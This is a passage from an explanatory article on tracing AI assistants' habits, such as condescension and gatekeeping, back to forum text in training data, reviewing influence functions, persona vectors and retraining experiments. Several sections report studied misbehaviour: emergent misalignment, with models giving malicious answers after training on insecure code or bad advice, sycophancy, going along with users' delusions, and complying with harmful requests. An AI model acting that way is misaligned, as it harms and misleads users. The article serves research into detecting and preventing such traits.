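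Suppose two forums, Alpha and Beta, each supply 2% of the tokens in a corpus, and the influence scores for a scolding reply add up to 150 over the whole corpus. Alpha's positive scores add up to 60 and its negative scores to −45, for a total of 15. That is 10% of the corpus total, or five times Alpha's share of the tokens. Beta's positive scores also add up to 60, but its negative scores add up to −80, for a total of −20, so its posts made the scolding less likely. A list of only the highest-scoring posts could make the two forums look equally responsible.

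Ruis, Mozes and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), but counted documents instead of adding up scores. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model they chose 40 factual and 40 maths questions, and scored 5 million passages from the training data. They compared each source's share of the 50 most influential passages with its share of the training data. For the maths questions, Stack Exchange appeared 50 times as often as expected in the smaller model's list and 62 times as often in the larger model's.

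The high ratio may partly reflect Stack Exchange's subject matter and format, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the site taught the models to do maths. Stack Exchange was similarly over-represented among the passages with the most negative scores, and also for control questions that looked like maths but needed no reasoning, such as one that stated the slope of a line and then asked for it. In the same way, Stack Overflow could have a high ratio for a scolding reply about Python simply because it contains a lot of Python.

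The influence of individual passages also differed greatly between the two models. For 36 questions that the researchers put to both, the correlation between the passages' scores averaged 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Yet Stack Exchange was heavily over-represented in both, so a website's total influence may be more consistent between models than any list of its most influential posts.

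Short lists are unreliable for small forums. If a forum supplies 0.1% of the text, a random list of 50 passages would contain an average of 0.05 passages from it. A single post on the list would make the forum appear 20 times as often as expected, even if the post was there by chance.

Adding up scores can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents. A very simple model might learn only how often people scold beginners. If ten of its 100 training replies are scoldings, all from one forum, it gives scolding a probability of 10%. The influence function estimates that removing one of the ten would lower the logarithm of that probability by 0.09. The ten estimates add up to 0.9, which implies that scolding would fall to about 4% without the forum's posts, but it would actually fall to zero because nobody scolds in the other 90 replies. Each estimate assumes that the other nine scoldings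 are still in the data, so the sum doesn't capture the effect of removing all ten.

Timing may matter too, but standard influence functions use only the finished model. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed 18 variants of the open Pythia models through 154 saved stages of pretraining. They estimated how far training on each passage moved the parameters towards their final values. Literary text contributed more to this movement early in training, and text about science and technology contributed more later. The measure isn't tied to any particular behaviour, but the result suggests that a forum's influence may depend partly on when its posts appear in training.

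### A controlled test of whether the scores are right

A list of influential documents can look convincing and still be wrong, because people can usually find some connection between a document and an answer. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on behaviours whose source they had established by retraining.

The researchers first chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and found all the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full corpus and a second on the corpus without those sentences. Then they kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences were probably responsible for the first model's correct answers. Finally, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

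The researchers trained the models, which used GPT-2's design, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. To study facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version than the incorrect one.

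The removed sentences clearly mattered for some patterns. Words such as "anymore" and "ever" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model chose the correct sentence for this pattern 86% of the time, but only 54% when trained without the relevant sentences, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property, using the best of three methods (GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC) on the largest models. It also gives results for BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

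| Property | Example | Influence functions | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% | Lower |
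| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 26% | Lower |

Word matching was perfect for reflexive pronouns because the correct and incorrect sentences differed by a single word, such as "himself". A search engine would therefore have been better than influence functions for finding the source of that behaviour.

Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives one name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

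Facts were also harder to remove than grammar. The researchers considered only facts whose two parts appeared together in at least ten training sentences. After they deleted those sentences, along with many that mentioned only one part, accuracy on these facts fell from about 20% by less than four percentage points. Models trained on the remaining text still learned more than half of the facts the full models had learned. They may have guessed some of these from related text, and the filter may have missed sentences that used other names.

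K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The researchers trained each model only once, and their models are small by current standards. They also chose properties they expected to depend on particular sentences, so less clearly defined properties may be harder to trace.

### Tracing influence to a group of Wikipedia editors

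A study of Wikipedia comes closest to tracing influence to an identifiable online group. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. Wikipedia keeps a history of every change, and the group shared its own records, so the researchers knew which passages its members had written in 125 edits across 115 articles.

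The researchers first used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B. They paired 36 passages by the group with 36 passages from the same articles on other subjects, such as a company's history. Then they ranked all 72 for each of 80 queries about animal welfare, such as one about a restaurant's policy on chickens. The group's passages made up 68% of the top five, when chance would give 50%. For 90 other queries about the same companies and people, the group's passages made up 52%, no different from chance.

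The group's passages were therefore more closely connected to questions about animal welfare than passages about store locations were. Plain word matching might have found the same thing, but the researchers don't report comparing the two methods. They also ranked the passages only against one another, so the result doesn't show how much the edits mattered compared with the rest of the model's training data.

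In a second test, the researchers used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through every step of training to estimate how each document affected the result. This requires too much computation for pretraining, so they gave a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, a short round of further training on 236 documents, half of them the group's edits and half random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated this five times with the documents in a different order. Each time, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were all edits by the group. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten were the group's edits. When the researchers left out sets of documents to check the estimates, the predicted effects matched the actual ranking in every run.

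The researchers also trained one copy of the smaller model on the edits and another on the random passages, then measured each copy's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the edits scored 8.4, the other copy 12.4 and the original model 11.9. In their abstract, Brazilek and colleagues describe the test text as held out from training, but in their account of the method, they train on all 118 passages of each kind and test on the same two sets. Some of the improvement could therefore be memorisation.

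The main problem with attributing these effects to the group is that none of the comparison passages were animal-welfare writing by other people. The model may have responded to the subject rather than to anything distinctive about the group. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest such a comparison for future work. They also point out that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot says to users. They disclose affiliations with animal-welfare organisations, and one of them belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

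They nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped leading commercial models, and estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiment. Part of that estimate comes from comparing the sizes of pretraining corpora. But the edits were half of the tiny training set in the MAGIC experiment, and would be a minute fraction of a commercial model's pretraining data. The study shows that influence functions can pick out one group's text from a small collection when that text has a distinctive subject. To trace a quirk to a forum's put-downs, they would have to distinguish those put-downs from many other people's writing on the same subject.

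### What this means for condescension

Condescension is harder to trace than anything in the controlled test. Sindlinger and colleagues could find reflexive pronouns with a filter, but no list of words picks out condescending posts. "Just read the documentation" can be an insult or friendly advice, depending on the question and what came before it. Without a reliable filter, researchers can't remove all the condescending text to establish where the behaviour came from, so they have no correct answer to check the scores against.

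A poorly chosen query could also give misleading results. For two of the four grammatical patterns, influence functions found the relevant training text only when the researchers subtracted the scores for the incorrect sentence from those for the correct one. A condescending answer about sorting a list in Python is mostly about Python, so its most influential documents may be too. A better query would compare that answer with a polite one containing the same information. The researcher would then repeat the comparison on many subjects, including some that the suspected forum never discusses.

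Even carefully matched pairs of passages may not be enough to measure the influence of style. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair covered the same subject but differed in one feature of style, such as hedging or moral language. When they applied MAGIC, the estimated effects shrank towards zero as they added pairs, and the largest effects changed direction between versions of the dataset. They concluded that passages differing only in style have nearly identical gradients, so random variation in training hides the difference.

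Yet the style of the passages did affect the models. Brazilek and Dunn further trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 passages with a given feature and another copy on 100 passages without it. They then compared how strongly each copy preferred an answer that favoured animal welfare to one with closely matched vocabulary that didn't. Nine of the ten features made a measurable difference. For example, confident claims strengthened the preference and hedged language weakened it. Several features had smaller effects in a model with 7 billion parameters.

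So a forum's tone could affect an assistant even if researchers found no influential condescending posts. This is one reason to look for documents that affect a persona vector (a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait), as well as those that affect the probability of a particular answer.

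## How can a whole trait be traced, and not just one answer?

A trait such as condescension can appear in many answers that have few words in common, but influence scores for any one answer tend to favour documents that share its subject or wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model they had trained partly on extreme opinions. When a user asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon, mentioning identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws in passing. The researchers grouped the training examples by theme and ranked the themes by their influence on this answer. Standard influence functions put legal terms, tax relief and food near the top, although these themes had little to do with the malice in the answer.

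Researchers can combine many answers that show the trait, so that the effects of the answers' different subjects partly cancel out. They can also look for what those answers have in common inside the model and trace that instead.

Either way, they need a test that separates documents with the right content from documents that merely look similar. *DataDignity* (2026) describes one for facts, using models trained on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with decoys that cover the same subjects but omit the facts needed to answer the test questions. An equivalent test for condescension would need polite decoys with the same subjects and vocabulary as the condescending posts.

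### How to build a persona vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues treated a trait as a direction in these activations. They worked with finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models and included impoliteness among their four traits. It works like this:

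1. The researchers write two descriptions, one of a character with the trait and one of a character with the opposite trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a fictional Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do.
2. The model writes continuations for both descriptions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 situations with five wordings of each description.
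3. A second model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that don't fit.
4. For each remaining continuation, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote. They then average the results within each group.
5. They subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait. The difference is the persona vector.

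The subtraction removes much of what the two groups share, such as their topics. Researchers check the resulting vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Steering with a good vector for impoliteness makes the model ruder.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working vectors from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. The text that creates these vectors must therefore be common enough to appear early, but the researchers left identifying it to future work. They also found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining, so these traits may be related. A vector meant for condescension could likewise capture hostility in general.

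### Scoring training examples by projection

With a persona vector, researchers can score a training example without choosing a query. They run the example through the model, average the activations, and measure how far that average extends along the vector. To compute this measurement, called a projection, they scale the vector to length 1, multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the average, and add the products. Kowal and colleagues call this score the vector filter.

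Chen and colleagues used a more careful score, the projection difference. It subtracts the projection of the reply the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)]

Here v stands for the persona vector and a for the average activations. According to Kowal and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify data that will give a model a particular trait. The calculation needs only the model as it was before training, so a developer could use it to flag examples in advance.

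Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 2) over its condescending answers and (2, 6) over its patient ones. Subtracting the patient average from the condescending one gives (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length 1. The table shows scores for two forum replies.

| Training reply | Activations | Model's own reply | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
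| A | (4, 1) | (3, 4) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| B | (6, 2) | (5.5, 2) | 2.0 | 0.3 |

B is the more condescending reply, but the model would have answered in nearly the same way, so training on B would probably change little. A differs much more from how the model usually answers and has the higher projection difference.

Researchers have also used projections to predict the effect of whole datasets. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied the preference data for an Olmo 3 assistant. They projected the difference between each preferred and rejected answer onto directions for different values, such as respect for intellectual property. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the model's values was 0.74. In *Predictive data debugging*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes predictions that account for about 90% of the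 variation in how much preference training changed different behaviours.

*Where do LLM values come from*, the longer account of the Olmo work, reports that many of the values rose or fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so part of the success may come from predicting that one tendency. It also notes that a positive projection means little by itself, because a vector may contain a component that most datasets share. A forum's score for condescension would therefore be informative only when compared with the scores of other forums.

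### From influence on an answer to influence on a trait

A projection measures how much a training example resembles a trait, but not how training on it would change the model. Concept Influence estimates that change by altering one part of the influence function. Instead of the loss on a chosen answer, it uses the strength of the trait while the model processes a test text:

trait strength = v · a(test text)

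score = −g(trait)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

The gradient g(trait) measures how fast the trait would strengthen if each parameter increased slightly. H and g(document) mean the same as in the previous section. The minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers a document's loss. With it, a positive score means giving the document more weight would strengthen the trait.

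Kowal and colleagues show how this formula reduces to a projection if one accepts several approximations:

1. Ignore the curvature by leaving out H⁻¹, as gradient similarity does. The score becomes −g(trait)ᵀ g(document).
2. Split both gradients at the layer that contains the persona vector. Let J be a table of how each activation in that layer changes with each parameter, and let d be how the document's loss changes with each activation. Then g(trait) = J(test)ᵀ v and g(document) = J(document)ᵀ d, so the score is −vᵀ J(test) J(document)ᵀ d.
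3. Leave out J(test) J(document)ᵀ as well. The score is now −v · d, which no longer depends on the test text.
4. The list −d points towards activations that would make the training reply more likely. Replace it with the difference between the activations for the training reply and those for the model's own reply. This gives the projection difference.
5. Leave out the model's own reply. This gives the vector filter.

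The fourth step makes a plausible substitution that isn't strictly derived. The third step matters most for tracing a forum habit, because J(test) J(document)ᵀ describes how much training on one text changes the activations for another. Without this product, a rude reply about Python gets the same score whether the researchers are investigating rude answers about Python or about bread.

### Testing the scores by retraining

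Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. They used two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four small datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the rest consisted of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths solutions with mistakes.

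The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset by their estimated effect on a trait, either evil or sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts). They removed the examples at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model on the rest, and had another model rate its answers.

In tests of Qwen for evil, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked best on all four datasets. A small share of the examples could also cause most of the harm. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

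Projections were competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't sound evil. But Concept Influence wasn't always the best method, since the projection difference did better for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical advice.

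The projections were also much faster. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time needed to prepare the Hessian for the last two.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Standard influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

On a dataset of conversations written by people, the fastest method did best. Training a Qwen base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8.

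### Why do some bad examples matter more than others?

When half of a dataset is benign, a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using only bad examples. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, ten times each.

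The researchers used the scores another model gave these answers instead of a persona vector. Each answer's gradient counted positively if the answer was better than the average for its question and negatively if it was worse. This cancelled out much of what good and bad answers share, such as being written in English. The researchers then retrained the model with different sets of examples removed, doing 12 training runs for each set.

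| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| Random 20% removed | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% removed | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | Almost 55% |

A model trained only on the least influential examples still misbehaved, so they weren't harmless, but they appear to have diluted the effect of the worst examples.

A training example may look harmful but have little effect on the model. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a classifier for harmful text identified the bad advice almost perfectly, more accurately than influence functions did. Yet removing the examples chosen by influence functions changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing those chosen by the classifier. Similarly, a program that reliably recognises condescending posts might not find the ones that contribute most to a model's condescension.

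Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some examples so influential. These examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally changed OLMo's behaviour less than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. So even a well-tested list of the posts behind a habit in one assistant might not apply to another.

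### A document can match a trait without causing it

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a direction inside GPT-4o that seemed to represent a type of character (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, then steered the model with them.

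One feature had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. To find out what it represented, the researchers looked at the pretraining documents that activated it most strongly. These were mostly quotations of toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Other features that affected misalignment responded to sarcastic bad advice and snarky reviews, which are closer to the behavior people complain about on forums.

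The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o learned its malice from those quotations. The documents came from WebText, the collection of Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, not from the data used to train the sparse autoencoder. A feature responds to any text of the right kind, including text the model has never seen. For example, a villain's speech written today could activate the feature in GPT-4o, even though it can't have been used to train the model.

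Text can also strengthen a feature without resembling the documents that activate it. Training on insecure code, which contains no villains, made the toxic persona feature more active. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were insecure, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the researchers' tests. If condescension works the same way, a forum's posts could activate a condescension feature most strongly even though the model learned much of the trait from less obvious text.

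Influence scores avoid part of this problem, because they estimate the effect of training on a document. But some document will always rank first, even if none matters much. *Where do LLM values come from* describes an Olmo model that learned during preference training to go along with a user's delusions. The highest-ranked training example favoured complying with a request, and the lowest-ranked favoured refusing. The ranking couldn't explain why the first kind of example had more effect on the model.

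### Do these methods work on ordinary habits?

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence outside small test datasets. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers made a vector from the difference between the model's answers before and after this training. They compared it with the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs. Removing the 30,000 closest matches and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%.

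The researchers also traced the behaviour to sources within the training data. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. A similar experiment could use forums as the sources.

Everyday habits have been much harder to filter out. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers used influence functions, methods based on activations, and other models as judges to look for the training examples behind various habits of an Olmo 3 assistant. For most habits, removing the examples chosen by any of these methods worked no better than removing random ones.

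One habit was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of all documents that each method ranked as most responsible didn't make the model say it less often. The same methods had worked when the researchers mixed harmful examples into benign data.

The researchers could also reproduce most of the assistant's general habits by training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone. This suggests that the model may have learned the habits earlier, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work could bring them out. If so, the source would be in the pretraining corpus rather than in the example answers used in post-training. It could be forum text, but it could also be many other kinds of text.

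### How would this work for gatekeeping?

Most tests of these methods use small datasets from the later stages of training and conspicuous traits, such as evil or sycophancy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, which presents another method based on activations, similarly concentrates on problems such as harmful content and hidden backdoors. Gatekeeping is milder, and a model that picked it up from forums may have done so during pretraining, from a vastly larger body of text. To trace it, researchers could combine the methods as follows:

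1. **Build a gatekeeping vector.** A model answers beginners' questions on many subjects, from programming to baking. For each question, it writes one answer that makes the beginner prove they deserve help and one that helps straight away, with the same facts and a similar length. The researchers subtract the average activations of the helpful answers from those of the gatekeeping ones.
2. **Check what the vector represents.** Steering with it should make the model turn beginners away on subjects that weren't in the examples. It should not just make the model rude, brief or inclined to talk about programming.
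3. **Label the corpus.** The researchers use web addresses to identify posts from the suspected forum, from gentler forums on the same subjects, and from other pages on those subjects. They take samples of equal size from each.
4. **Score the posts.** A forum question can serve as the prompt and each answer as the training reply, so the researchers can start with the projection difference and use Concept Influence on a smaller sample. They compare the average score per post between forums, then weight each average by the amount of text the forum supplies.
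5. **Retrain.** The researchers train one model without the suspected forum's highest-scoring posts. They train others without random posts from that forum, and without equally high-scoring posts from elsewhere. Then they measure how often each model gatekeeps, repeating the runs to allow for chance.

Researchers would need to sample an open corpus such as Dolma 3, which contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring all of them on the same hardware would take more than two years with the vector filter and about 46 years with an influence function.

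As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for gatekeeping. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to trace abilities. They sorted most of Dolma 3 into 576 categories, each combining a topic with a format, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They then used TrackStar to estimate how 5.68 million sampled documents influenced Olmo 3's performance on four tests, and averaged the estimates within each category.

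One test, SocialIQA, asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums had the most positive influence on it. Technical documentation was the most influential format for the other three tests, which covered science and social-science knowledge.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by "unlearning", or training the existing model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents, rather than retraining from scratch. Unlearning the most influential documents on a topic hurt performance on SocialIQA more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. Evidence of this difference was weak for one of the other three tests and absent for the remaining two.

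To adapt this design to gatekeeping, researchers would have to replace the test questions with a measure of the trait. They would also have to replace the broad format labels with individual forums, because the label "question-and-answer forum" covers both patient and impatient communities. They would need a model with public training data, which few developers release, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). If they found that a forum had made Olmo more inclined to gatekeep, they would still need separate evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, because the most influential examples can differ so much between models.

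## What happens when a model is trained on one community's text?

Influence scores and projections are only predictions. Researchers can check them by training one model with a community's text and another without it, then comparing how the two behave.

### Why training is a stronger test than a score

The predictions can fail, as they did for most of the Olmo assistant's everyday habits. They can also miss the effects of style, which Brazilek and Dunn detected only by training and testing models.

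Whether researchers add a community's text or remove it, they need a fair comparison model.

Suppose researchers train a model on Stack Overflow answers and it becomes curt. To test whether the forum's style caused this, they need a comparison model trained on the same amount of text from elsewhere, since more training usually changes a model more. That text should cover the same topics, or the two models may differ only because one has learned more about programming. Both models also need identical post-training, because it can change an assistant's manner more than the forum text did.

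A model trained only on short posts will also tend to write short answers, whatever the tone of the posts. This makes terseness awkward to test, because researchers who match the length of the posts remove part of the habit they are looking for.

As of December 2026, no published experiment on a forum's text seems to hold all of these things constant. The closest tests of a community's text used 4chan and Twitter. Researchers have also run related experiments with text about AI and about fictional characters.

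### Adding 4chan to clean text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. Every version got the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers trained two models at each level, with different random seeds.

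The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They steered the models away from toxicity using directions that separated toxic from harmless text in 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, and training on preference data. The table compares the models trained without 4chan with those trained on 10% 4chan.

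| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

After every treatment, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on web text from 2.62 to 3.23, and the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. But with weak steering, the 4chan model scored lower on Toxigen than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss was only 2.65.

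Li and colleagues think this happens because a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity with a direction that overlaps with those for unrelated concepts, so pushing against it disturbs those concepts too. To test this, they trained a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns with only four activations. Training on more examples of a rare pattern reduced the overlap between that pattern's direction and the others.

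The evidence from OLMo is more modest. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model whose training data was 25% 4chan than for the clean one. The improvement was clearest among the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which are the ones used for steering.

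Adding more 4chan text to the training data didn't always improve results. With steering, toxicity fell until 4chan's share of the data reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, the Toxigen score was best at 15%.

Toxic text from other sources might have had the same effect as the 4chan posts, and the experiment can't rule this out. The researchers added the posts to a fixed amount of clean text, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they didn't train a comparison model with the same amount of extra text from a politer forum.

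The results also show that a removal test can give opposite answers at different stages of training. Comparing the two base models suggests that 4chan data made the model more toxic, but comparing them after preference training suggests that it made the model less toxic. The later comparison matters more for claims about an assistant's quirks.

### Would filtering out a forum remove its manners?

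Even the model trained without 4chan scored 41.4 on Toxigen. Many of the prompts in that test are hateful themselves, which probably raises the score, but the model had clearly learned from other text how to continue them.

Cleaning a whole corpus can have a larger effect than removing one forum. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that removing toxicity from a corpus before training made the model substantially less toxic, with little effect on its performance at other tasks. It also argues that cleaning the text first saves work in later training, though the 4chan experiment suggests that it could make that work harder. In some cases, heavy cleaning also weakened sarcasm and emotional intensity.

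Filtering may work better for facts than for manners. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted relearning the subject through as many as 300 million tokens of further training. The researchers suspect that filtering worked because only a small share of documents contain such precise knowledge, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic. This explanation is speculative and rests partly on the 4chan result. If it is right, filtering out a programming forum might remove some obscure facts about software but leave the model just as able to be condescending.

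### Training on popular tweets

One way to study a community's norms is to train a model on the posts its members rewarded. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using posts from Twitter, now X. They continued pretraining four finished assistants on posts shorter than 30 tokens that had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. They trained control copies on posts longer than 100 tokens that had none. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

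The researchers then trained every copy, along with the original models, on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions. They tested all the models with TRAIT, a personality test with multiple-choice questions about how the model would act in specific situations. The table gives the psychopathy scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Without tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
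|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but training on the control posts alone, which were long and had no likes, raised it to 39.7. Just over half of the increase therefore also occurred with the control posts, and only the remaining 36 points could be due to differences between the two sets of posts.

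The control's effect might come from Twitter text in general, or from training a finished assistant on any raw text, which can undo some of its post-training. The researchers trained another copy of Llama on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, but they didn't report its personality scores. This copy did comply more with harmful requests. Its risk score on one test rose from 61.4 to 75.2, so ordinary web text can also weaken an assistant's training.

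The other three models showed nothing comparable. In all three, training on the popular tweets produced a higher psychopathy score than training on the control tweets, but two of the differences were smaller than 1.5 points. Training Qwen 3 4B on either set of tweets nearly eliminated the psychopathy measured in the original model.

Llama's scores also varied erratically with the mixture. The psychopathy score was 39.3 with 20% popular tweets, 29.4 with 50%, and 74.1 with 80%. In a second experiment, another model sorted the tweets by quality instead. The psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on the good tweets and 46.1 after training on the bad ones, but only 9.3 after training on a mixture that was 80% bad. Chance may explain much of this variation, since the tables give only one result for each mixture.

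It's also unclear what a score of 75.7 means. The same copy of Llama scored 89.8 for conscientiousness, slightly higher than before it was trained on tweets. A thoroughly callous character probably wouldn't give such answers.

The main experiment can't show whether popularity or length mattered, because the popular tweets were short and the unpopular ones long. Xing and colleagues separated the two for some other tests, but not for the personality test. Popularity had the larger effect on scientific reasoning, while length had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests. The popular tweets were also angrier and more negative, and referred to their authors more often, so tone could have contributed.

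The control tweets were unusual too, because they were longer than 100 tokens and only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection were that long. When the researchers trained Llama on randomly chosen tweets, its risk score for harmful requests was 83.1, much closer to the score for popular tweets (88.8) than to the score for the control tweets (68.0). Comparing popular tweets with this control group may therefore make them look more exceptional than they are.

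Researchers would need to compare popular and unpopular tweets of the same length on the same subjects to learn how Twitter's users influence a model by rewarding some posts over others.

### Do models trained on forum text become less agreeable?

Wang and colleagues trained 11 variants of Llama-3-8B on parts of the Pile and named each after a character. The training data for three of them included forum text from Stack Exchange or Hacker News, always mixed with text from other sources. The researchers tested the variants with a personality questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5.

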